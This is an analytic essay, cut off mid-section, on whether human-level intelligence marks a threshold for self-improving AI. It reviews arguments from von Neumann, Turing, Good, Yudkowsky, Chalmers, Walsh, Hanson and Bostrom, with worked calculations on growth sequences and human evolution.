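# Is human-level intelligence a threshold for self-improving AI?

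## What the claim says and where it came from

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence rest on the claim that once AI becomes about as capable as people, it will begin to improve itself and soon far surpass them. If the claim is right, there may be little time to learn from AI of intermediate ability before much stronger AI arrives. If it is wrong, AI could pass human ability without anything in particular happening at that point.

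The claim is that self-improvement has a threshold and that this threshold lies at human level. Someone can accept the first part without the second, and the early writers on the subject argued mostly for the first.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term very broadly. He applies it whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, whether a system rewrites its own files or builds a new system from scratch, and even if the gains soon fizzle out. He counts AI's 2022 discovery of a more efficient way to multiply matrices as a minor early case. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates and carries AI far beyond human ability. The self-improvement threshold is the level of ability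 above which a system's improvements to AI lead to further improvements without petering out. A laboratory whose AI writes some of the code for its successor therefore already has recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense, even if the AI is far below the threshold.

### Von Neumann, Turing and Good

The mathematician John von Neumann described a similar threshold in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, though his subject was reproduction, not intelligence. He started from two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because it must contain a description of the part as well as the means of making it, which suggests that machines that build machines should get simpler with each generation. Yet among living things, simple organisms have had more complicated descendants.

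Von Neumann proposed that automata which build other automata have "a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative", in a passage quoted in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). Above that size, synthesis "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton building others more complex and more capable than itself. By complexity he meant roughly the "potentiality to do things", which he admitted he could not measure. Using the number of parts as a crude substitute, he guessed that the minimum was in the millions.

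The words "if properly arranged" mean that sufficient size makes growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. Von Neumann's own examples of things above the critical size were living organisms, which have been producing more complex descendants since long before there were brains. His argument shows that a constructive process can have a threshold, but it gives no reason to put one at human intelligence. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to language models by asking whether a program has enough access to its own workings, instead of counting parts. The critical size is also different from the "singularity", another term that writers on AI trace to von Neumann. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge thought von Neumann had used that word for the acceleration of ordinary progress, not for superhuman machines.

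Alan Turing applied the idea to minds the following year. He was answering an objection that goes back to Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on computing, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. Turing (1950) suggested that an idea put into a machine might be like a neutron entering an atomic pile, as people then called a nuclear reactor. The disturbance dies away in a small pile, but in a large enough one it grows until it destroys the pile. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea given to such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" of people were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He judged animals to be well below the threshold. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

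Turing called this image, and the comparison that followed, "recitations tending to produce belief". The image places the threshold within the human range, with most people below it, so it implies that ideas would die out in a machine equal to the average person.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, turned the image into an argument about machines that design machines. Each time he made the argument, he worded the condition for the first machine differently. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, collected the versions. In a 1959 lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good required only a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million. Engineers could then set it to work on a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.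 Three years later, Good (1962) had a definite level in mind. He imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a lizard, then one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and more economical design.

The most widely quoted version of the claim comes from Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

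Good put his condition far above human level in every field at once. This condition is sufficient, since a machine this able would surely be a better designer than any person. It leaves open whether a weaker machine, including one merely equal to a person, could start the process. His definition also compares the machine with "any man", one at a time, so a machine could beat every computer scientist individually and still get less done than all of them together.

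One early statement does name the ordinary person, but its attribution is disputed. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in *Life* magazine as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. The machine would educate itself to genius level in a few months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Muehlhauser reports that Minsky vehemently denied having said this, and years later Minsky called the quotation made up.

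### The multiplication factor

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument leaves out how large each gain would be relative to the last. Each machine could design a better successor, yet the gains could shrink so quickly that they add up to very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) returned to the atomic pile to explain this missing quantity in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

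A neutron that strikes a uranium atom can split it, releasing more neutrons, which may split other atoms or escape from the pile. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. When k is below one, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the one before, so a burst dies away. One neutron then leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including itself, which is 10 if k is 0.9, 100 if k is 0.99, and 1,000 if k is 0.999. At k = 1 the total has no limit, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially while k stays above one.

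The first human-made pile to cross that line was built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that it would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. As his team added the 57th, they inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. On 2 December 1942 they pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron level rose and then settled at a higher level. At 3:25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the reading would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, which works out to fourteen doublings, or a rise of about 16,000 times.

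In that final run k was 1.0006. The last pull had raised k slightly, just as the earlier ones had, but this time k passed one, so a gradual change in the cause produced an abrupt change in the outcome.

For AI, k is the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. Systems might get steadily better at AI research for years, slowly raising k, with no effect except faster progress by human researchers. Then one more ordinary gain could take k past one, and the system that did so might not look much different from the one before it.

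Past the threshold, the speed of growth also depends on the generation time, which is how long one full round of the loop takes. Yudkowsky's account of the pile illustrates this. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from fission come late, from the further decay of short-lived products. Without them k was only 0.9946, so the chain reaction could not sustain itself without waiting for them. Had k been 1.0006 with the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. At that value of k a doubling takes about 1,150 generations in either case, so the difference comes from how long each generation lasts. An AI research loop that has to wait for new chip factories could likewise be past the threshold and still be slow.

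Yudkowsky said explicitly that he was not arguing by analogy, and the pile is a poor guide to AI. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict which pull of the rod would start a self-sustaining chain reaction, but nobody understands nearly as precisely how hard it is to improve a thinking machine. Researchers use up the easy improvements first, so k can fall back below one after rising above it. A capable AI might also find ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks can't push out a control rod.

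Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes. In the "fizzle", k is well below one because each further gain in performance requires exponentially more computing. In the "combustion", k is slightly above one, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually as it takes over more of the work. In the "explosion", k is far above one on short timescales because an AI can use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms, which people have never been able to do with their brains. Yudkowsky supposed that even in the fizzle, engineers build a machine as able as von Neumann, so AI reaches the genius end of the human range without crossing a threshold. Millions of copies accomplish only slightly more than one, they are not worth what they cost, and life goes on much as before.

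Five years earlier, in the post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky had argued that such middle courses are unlikely. He thought a loop in which AI improves AI should either peter out or run away, because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace people could follow. A commenter objected that the equation for compound growth, which Yudkowsky had used as his illustration, allows any rate of growth and sets no boundary between slow and fast. The objection seems fair as far as the equation goes. Fermi's pile ran in the middle region for 28 minutes, though only because Fermi knew where that region was and aimed for it.

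AI could also pass people quickly without any threshold. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It reaches 24 after five years, 73 after six and 219 after seven. It crosses nearly the whole span of human scores in about two years, at the same steady rate and without improving itself. A quick passage through the human range is therefore weak evidence that k has passed one.

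### What "human level" can mean

Forecasters use "human level" to mean at least three things: the ability of an average person, of an expert in some field, or of a whole research community. Minsky, as Darrach reported him, was referring to an average person, while Good's infant Newton was to grow up into an expert. A community's ability is a different kind of standard because it depends on the number of people and how they are organised, as well as on their talent.

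As early as 1985, Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of machine learning, listed self-improvement and human-level ability as separate milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. One was a machine that "could usefully work on the problem of self-improvement", and another was a machine with problem-solving ability near that of a single human in areas such as mathematics and science. A third was a machine with the capacity of the entire computer science community, and after that came one with many times that capacity.

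He expected useful self-improvement to come a few years before human-level ability. Once a machine matched one human, he allowed about ten years to build ten thousand copies and so equal the research community, then roughly eleven more, at a steady rate of spending, to exceed it a hundredfold. In his model the sharp acceleration comes in this last period, when artificial researchers rival human ones in number, rather than when a machine first matches one human. His dates depended on computing costs halving every four years, but the order of his milestones does not.

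In his book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described another point, which he called the "crossover". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes it as the stage at which the AI does much of the work of improving itself. An AI can reach the crossover before or after it reaches human level in any of the three senses, depending on how many people are working on it and how much of the work they hand over to it.

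### Four readings of the threshold

When people say that human level is the threshold, they may mean any of four things, and arguments for one often pass as arguments for another:

- The machine matches its designers, so that it can do to its successor what they did to it. David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion starts here.
- The machine is just clever enough to start a civilization, as humans presumably were when they started theirs.
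- The machine can understand anything that can be understood at all, given time and memory. On this reading people have already crossed a line beyond which there are no more such lines.
- Research on AI sustains itself, with each improvement leading on average to at least one more. Here the threshold belongs to the whole loop of machines, people, computers and experiments.

Only the last of these is the condition k > 1. The other three describe a mind, and it takes a further argument to show that such a mind would lead to a loop that keeps going.

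The readings can give very different results for the same imaginary machine. Suppose a program can only speed up the code that trains AI systems. It cannot hold a conversation or start a civilization, and it is worse at most things than the engineers who wrote it. Yet if each speed-up helps the next version find more than one further speed-up of the same size, the research sustains itself until the possible speed-ups run out.

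Machines with the mind of an able farmer from six thousand years ago could found cities if there were enough of them, and with schooling they might come to understand whatever people can. But they would make no improvements in an AI laboratory without that schooling.

An AI could also be exactly as able as one good AI researcher, work at human speed, and cost a researcher's salary. It would match its designers, but in a laboratory that already employs a thousand such people it would add only a thousandth to the staff, and k would hardly change. If the laboratory could afford ten thousand copies, k might well exceed one, but that would be due to the cost of a copy, since each copy would be no more able than before.

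## The argument that a machine equal to its designers can surpass them

The simplest reason for placing the threshold at human level is that people are the ones who build AI. A machine that could do everything its builders did could take over the work where they left off. In outline, the argument is:

1. People designed the machine.
2. A machine equal to those people can do the same design work.
3. It can therefore design a machine at least slightly better than itself.
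4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and so on.

But being able to design an equal doesn't imply being able to design something better. People who build a machine equal to themselves have shown only that minds at their level can produce other minds at that level. The machine could presumably do the same and build another machine as able as itself. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) makes this point and adds that it doesn't follow logically that either the people or the machine can improve without limit. Good avoided the problem by starting with a machine that could already outdo the best human design. Because humans had designed that machine, it could design one better than itself.

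### Chalmers's extendible method

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) makes the argument for machines that start at human level. He defines "AI" as at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. "Soon" means within decades, so he isn't committed to a sudden jump. Each claim also carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

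To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on an extendible method, his term for a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, currently the standard way of making human-level intelligence, isn't obviously extendible because, as he notes, having better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, has a similar limit, because beyond a certain point making the simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Ordinary programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution look more promising, since engineers can usually improve them.

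The definition already includes the possibility of improvement, so the question is whether human-level AI will come from a method of this kind. Chalmers thinks it probably will, or that it will soon lead to such a method. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that a small, finite extension is enough, because he uses the method only to get from AI to AI+. But his "AI" may be no more intelligent than the average person, so the extension has to reach from there to beyond the most intelligent person alive.

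In this part of the argument, people extend the method. The human-level machine does no design work, and its existence only shows that the method has reached human level. Machines start designing machines at AI+. Chalmers says the process could even start with a system far below human level, provided that the system could improve itself or design something better. He regards people as the clearest case of a system that can amplify intelligence in this way. For him, the important question is therefore whether people have reached a "takeoff point", the level at which a system can create systems more intelligent than itself.

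### Why the sequence grows

The next part of the argument is meant to show that machines designing machines will go far beyond AI+. Chalmers uses AI₁ for the first AI+ and AI₀ for its creators. He writes δ (delta) for the amount by which AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀. A later machine counts as the next in the sequence only if it is more intelligent than its maker by at least δ.

Chalmers bases his expectation that each machine can make such a successor on the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people have an intelligence of 100 on some scale, and that the best machine they can design has 150. The machine is 50 points above them, so by the thesis the best machine it can design is 50 points above the best they can design, at 200. That machine can design one at 250, and so on.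 If each machine is instead 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the 49th machine passes 100 times the human level, which Chalmers suggests as one possible mark of superintelligence. The thesis only has to hold for enough rounds to reach that level.

The table compares three sequences that start at 100 and gain 50 points in the first round. In one, every gain is 50. In another, each gain is half the previous one. In the last, each gain is 50 divided by the round number, which gives 50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and so on.

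| After round | Equal gains | Halving gains | Gains of 50 ÷ round number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 175 | 175 |
| 3 | 250 | 187.5 | 191.7 |
| 4 | 300 | 193.8 | 204.2 |
| 10 | 600 | 199.9 | 246.4 |
| 31 | 1,650 | just under 200 | 301.4 |

With halving gains, every machine is better than its maker and can design a still better successor, as the four-step argument requires. Yet no machine ever reaches 200, because with k at 0.5 all the gains together come to only twice the first one. *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), uses this case to argue against runaway growth, observing that a system could improve itself an infinite number of times without ever doubling its intelligence. A series of machines, each slightly better than the last, is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion. The proportionality thesis is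 the premise that rules out this kind of convergence, which Chalmers himself illustrates with gains that fall from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5.

Gains can also keep shrinking while their total grows without limit. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, made this point in reply to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), using the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. The last column of the table follows this series. Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but growth this slow would hardly be an explosion. The system reaches three times its starting level in round 31 and takes about 37 million rounds to reach ten times that level.

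All these sequences depend on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. For example, no machine can score above 100 per cent on an exam with a fixed number of questions, so the scores in any series of improvements converge however able the machines become. He asks only for a scale that fits reasonably well with the ordinary meaning of intelligence.

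He also offers a version of the argument that avoids the word. Suppose that people can build systems better than themselves at programming, and that better programmers can build proportionately better programmers. Programming ability would then explode, along with any abilities that go with it, such as some kinds of reasoning. If this version is right, a machine needs to match its designers only in programming, so it could reach the threshold well before it matches people overall.

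Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. His main example is that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. The example illustrates well how a little extra ability can lead to a much more important invention, but the thesis concerns the intelligence of the thing designed, and the machines Turing helped design had hardly any.

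A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that shows how much depends on this premise. If we trained a "superteacher" who was better at teaching than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that ordinary training could produce a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, since the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns. AI designers may be able to escape those limits, but they would need to show that they can. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish that intelligence will explode.

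Chalmers came to think that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked this part of the case. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) argues that the whole hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth.

### Walsh's objections

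Walsh thought in 2016 that superhuman AI was only 30 or 40 years away, but he disputes that runaway growth would follow. He sees nothing special about human intelligence. The usual reason for treating it as a tipping point is that only humans are clever enough to design new intelligence. Walsh thinks this is circular because it assumes that people are clever enough to design a machine that can start the process, which is the question at issue.

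This is a fair criticism of the four-step argument, which begins by assuming a machine that people have designed. It is weaker against Chalmers, who gives separate reasons for thinking that people can build human-level AI. One is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Another is that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to simulate.

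Chalmers later relied less on the evolutionary reason because of an objection from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Evolution might produce intelligence only by extraordinary luck, on very few planets. Anyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on one of those planets, so our existence tells us little about the answer. This left emulation as his main route to human-level AI, but he also gives it as an example of a method that may not extend beyond that level. He answers that emulated brains running very fast, or in large numbers, could help to find a method that does.

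The charge of circularity also weakens as AI improves. If a machine equal to its designers exists, nobody has to assume that people can build one. But Walsh adds that even a superhuman machine might not set off runaway growth, and building a human-level machine wouldn't settle that.

His other main objection is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve the system that learns it. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had made computers far better at recognising speech. But this had not led those systems to improve deep learning, and human researchers had to find each improvement. People have a similar limitation. They can learn a particular skill much more easily than they can get better at learning in general, and IQ scores have risen only slowly over the past century.

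Walsh directs this objection at Chalmers's claim that once machine learning has produced AI, "we" will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Chalmers means human researchers, so his claim doesn't depend on whether the system could improve the algorithm itself. Walsh has a better reply, which is that progress in learning algorithms has been neither fast nor easy. He says the algorithms often reach a ceiling on a task, and no amount of adjustment gets them past it.

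The difference between doing a task and improving the learner matters more in later rounds, when machines do the designing. A machine equal to its designers by definition shares their skill at improving learning algorithms. Yampolskiy similarly argues that a superintelligence would be better than people at AI research because it would be better than people at everything. This answers Walsh, but only by raising the standard the machine has to meet. The average person can't improve a learning algorithm, so a machine only as able as the average person couldn't either, even though it would count as AI under Chalmers's definition. For this argument to work, "human level" has to mean the level of an expert in AI research.

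Yampolskiy still calls this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, because nobody knows whether it is possible to keep improving intelligence. Walsh's comparison with human learning seems weaker, because people trying to become better learners are limited to the brains they have, while AI researchers can replace a system with a new one.

### When the designer is a community

A large number of people design a modern AI system together, using tools that other people made and a literature that nobody has read in full. A machine equal to one expert AI researcher is therefore not equal to the whole group that designed it.

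The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this objection in 2008, in blog posts reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeping the results to itself, until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of rapidly improving tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood what such tools would look like before almost anyone else, and his skilled team worked on them for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.

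Hanson doubts that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools depend on a few big ideas and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. He asks why a single AI, or a small team of AIs, should manage without such a community when UberTool could not.

The claim Hanson disputes is narrower than the claim that human-level AI can start a self-sustaining process. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later passage in which Hanson says he doubts a "local" explosion, where one AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and quickly pull ahead. Human-level AIs spread across the whole economy could speed up AI research without a local explosion.

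Engelbart's team is also only one example, and his tools could not improve the people who used them. People still had to think of each new tool. An AI that redesigned AI would improve the designer as well as the tools. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky attributed much of the difference to how quickly a project's output becomes an input to further work.

Hall's objection applies more directly to a machine at human level. A single mind can get stuck in a mistaken way of thinking, even with unlimited time. A scientific community contains people with different biases, and one of them may eventually hit on an approach that fits the facts, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift when most geologists rejected it. Hall therefore concludes that self-improvement can feed on itself without limit only once there is a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He expects this to make any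 takeoff slower than people had imagined.

But Hall also thinks that anyone who can build a human-level machine can build one that emulates the scientific community. Although a single human-level machine would not be enough, he sees no need for a fundamentally better kind of mind. He argues by analogy with the history of science, which has kept advancing even though every scientist is limited and eventually dies. The analogy is suggestive, but he has no example of a community of machines doing the same.

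### Copies and speed

Software is easy to copy, so one automated researcher can become many. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which extends Chalmers's analysis, assumes from the start that a society of software agents would design the next generation. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the future of AI, describes a scenario in which a leading laboratory replaces its few hundred researchers and engineers with tens of millions of automated ones, more than 100,000 times as many, working day and night.

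Faster computers would add to the effect. Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast as a person on hardware of the same cost. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in about two weeks. Computer speed would have to double every year for this to happen. If it doubled every two years, the rate Walsh gives for the number of transistors on a chip, the gain over ten years would be only 32 times, and a lifetime's output would take more than a year.

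Chalmers relies on speed and numbers in case intelligence itself has a limit. He suggests that even if machines could never be much cleverer than people, a system might do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. In this extreme case, the same number of equally able minds would each have to think about 158 million times as fast as a person.

Faster machines can also shorten each round of design. Suppose it takes two years of work to design a machine that is twice as fast as its maker and 10 per cent more intelligent. The new machine can do the next two years of work in one year, its successor needs six months, and the one after that needs three. The rounds add up to less than four years, however many there are. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics would stop this growth long before it reached infinity. The calculation also leaves out anything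 that doesn't speed up with the designer, such as manufacturing a chip or running an experiment.

Walsh objects that speed is no substitute for intelligence, since a faster-thinking dog still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy replies that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play a decent game, though he admits this is speculation. Either way, the dog is a poor comparison if the machine is already as good as an AI researcher, because researchers can already do AI research and faster ones would do more of it.

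It matters whether the machine has reached its designers' level. Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself at an accelerating rate. He chose 140 because he took it to be roughly what a research scientist needs. These numbers are guesses, but his question is a good one because extra copies and speed help only if the machine can use the extra work to find better designs.

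A million copies of one researcher would also begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they might all get stuck on the same problems. A laboratory could train them differently or assign them different approaches, which might recover some of the variety that Hall thinks science depends on. If that worked, copying would largely answer the community objection.

### Improving one's own source code

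The threshold could also lie above human level. Yampolskiy repeats an argument from his earlier work that people, some of them programmers, already have access to their own source code in the form of DNA, yet don't understand how it produces their intelligence, much less how to change it to produce more. A machine as intelligent as a person might also fail to understand its own code. Yampolskiy adds that nobody knows how far above human ability an AI would have to be to understand itself.

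However, the four-step argument concerns a machine that can repeat the work of its own designers. Evolution produced the human brain, and no human has ever repeated that work. Our failure to improve ourselves through DNA is therefore not a case of designers failing to improve on their own design.

AI also has practical advantages. Yampolskiy says that software is easy to copy and quick to edit, "unlike DNA". An engineer can change a copy of an AI system, test it, and delete it if the change was a mistake. Testing a change to the human genome meant to raise adult intelligence would take about twenty years, and nobody could undo the change in the person tested.

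AI made by machine learning is still only partly documented. Engineers write the training program and can record the data and settings. Training produces the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and researchers understand only some of what these weights do. A machine that tried to improve itself by studying its own weights might therefore be in much the same position as a biologist studying a genome.

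But the machine's designers built it without fully understanding its weights, by improving the training program and the data, and a machine as able as its designers could build its successor the same way. The engineer Igor Aleksander had argued that designing a superhuman intelligence requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers gave a similar answer, that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligence by a different route from the one that produced ours, so the designer doesn't need a complete theory of its own mind.

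An emulated human brain would have a harder time improving itself. It would be as able as a person and could copy and edit its own code, but its design would come from evolution, so it would have no training program to improve. It could test changes on copies of itself and keep the ones that helped, which is far more than people can do with their DNA. If that didn't work, it would have to find another way to build AI, just as its human makers would.

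## The argument that humans are barely clever enough for civilization

Evolution also produced minds by improving earlier ones, and some writers take its record as a reason to put the threshold at human level. Nick Bostrom writes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*). He thinks we filled this niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well suited to it.

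Suppose that a species needs some minimum intelligence to start a civilization, that evolution raised our ancestors towards that minimum very slowly, and that they started one soon after passing it. Knowledge and tools then accumulated much faster than genes could change, so evolution would not have had time to take humans far above the minimum.

Bostrom's figures for economic growth show how fast the later part of this history has been. A few hundred thousand years ago, productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, the same growth took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. Part of the acceleration comes simply from the economy's size, since a larger economy adds more at the same percentage rate. Still, two centuries is only about seven generations, which is very little time for evolution.

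If the argument is right, human level is the point at which technology becomes possible. It's no coincidence that we are there, because any species that wonders how clever it must be to build AI will do so soon after passing the minimum for civilization. There would also be plenty of room for greater intelligence than ours. Bostrom, as quoted on organism.earth, makes a weaker claim that doesn't depend on how recently we passed that minimum. He sees no reason to suppose that *Homo sapiens* has reached the highest level of intelligence biology allows.

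### How much people could have changed since the ice age

The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and farming began around that time. At 27 years per generation, that is about 430 generations. How much people have evolved since then depends on the response to selection, which is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next.

If average intelligence had risen by 0.001 standard deviations a generation since farming began, the total gain would be 0.4 standard deviations, or about 6 IQ points, and people today would be only slightly cleverer than the first farmers. If it had risen by 0.01 standard deviations a generation, the total gain would be over 4 standard deviations, or about 65 points. The average person today would then be cleverer than all but about one in 100,000 of the people alive when farming began, and far above the minimum needed for civilization.

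The higher rate doesn't require strong selection. Breeders predict how much a trait's average will change in one generation by multiplying its heritability, the share of its variation that comes from genes, by the selection differential, which is how far the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, exceeds that of their whole generation. If heritability is one half, a change of 0.01 standard deviations needs a selection differential of only 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.3 IQ points. Nobody would notice so small a difference in everyday life, though selection would have to keep favouring higher intelligence for 430 generations.

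The fossil record suggests that the long-run rate was far lower. According to Yudkowsky, brain size increased only about fourfold over five million years, or roughly 185,000 generations. Brain volume among living people has a standard deviation of about a tenth of the average, so the increase is seven or eight standard deviations, or about 0.00004 standard deviations per generation. Brain size is only a rough proxy for intelligence, and the rate could have been much higher during shorter periods.

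Farming may have set off a spell of faster evolution. Yudkowsky cites a 2007 claim by Hawks and colleagues that human genetic change may have become a hundred times faster since agriculture began. A hundred times the long-run rate for brain size would be 0.004 standard deviations a generation, or about 1.8 standard deviations in total since the ice age. This is probably too high for intelligence because, as Yudkowsky says, much of the change may have affected the digestion of milk and wheat, or skin colour at different latitudes.

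Genomes from ancient skeletons show rapid selection on milk digestion and skin colour in Europe, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence. Researchers have to score them using gene variants that predict schooling or test results among living people, and those variants may not have had the same effects in early farmers.

New mutations can't have contributed much to any recent change in human intelligence. According to the standard formulas Yudkowsky gives, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. With an advantage of 3 per cent and half a million people, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations, about twice the number since the ice age. Any large recent change would therefore have come mainly from existing variants becoming more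 common.

### Why farming came so late

This calculation measures time from the start of farming, as though people had only just become able to farm. But *Homo sapiens* fossils date back about 300,000 years, and farming later arose independently in several regions, including the Near East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes, within several thousand years of each other.

If a genetic change had just made people clever enough to farm, it's hard to see why it would have happened at about the same time in populations that had almost no contact. A simpler explanation is that these populations all inherited the ability from shared ancestors. If so, people had it by the time they settled New Guinea about 50,000 years ago, and civilization began long after they became able to start it.

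The table gives the total change in average intelligence, in standard deviations, for three possible dates and three rates of change.

| When people became able to farm | Generations since | At 0.00004 a generation | At 0.001 | At 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,700 years ago | 433 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 50,000 years ago | 1,852 | 0.07 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 300,000 years ago | 11,111 | 0.4 | 11 | 111 |

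The largest numbers are absurd, so selection can't have been that strong in one direction for that long. At the long-run rate for brain size, people would still be within half a standard deviation of the minimum intelligence needed for civilization even if they had reached it 300,000 years ago. At 0.001 standard deviations a generation, they would be well above it if they had reached it 50,000 years ago. Bostrom's conclusion is therefore compatible with a long delay before farming only if selection on intelligence was very weak throughout.

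Climate would explain why farming began in so many places around the same time. The ice age climate was colder, drier and less stable, and plants grew more slowly because the air held less carbon dioxide. But an earlier warm period, about 125,000 years ago, lasted for thousands of years and left no sign of farming. Perhaps there were too few people then, or they hadn't yet built up enough knowledge of plants, or they were less able. Population growth could also have pushed people into farming once wild food ran short, but it's unclear why this would have happened in such different places at similar times. Climate together with slowly accumulated knowledge seems the most plausible explanation, but it doesn't rule out a change in ability as well.

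A larger population can also make up for lower ability. Suppose important inventions come from people at least three standard deviations above today's average, who make up about 1 in 740 of the population. If the average were 0.43 standard deviations lower, only about 1 in 3,300 would reach that level, but a population four and a half times as large would contain as many such people. On this picture, the minimum intelligence a species needs to start a civilization depends on its population size and the climate it lives in.

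### What the growth of hominid brains suggests

Yudkowsky uses evolution to answer a different question, whether each further gain in intelligence takes much more effort than the last. It does in the "fizzle", his scenario for k well below one. He thinks the history of the hominids (our ancestors and their relatives since the split from chimpanzees) counts against that pattern.

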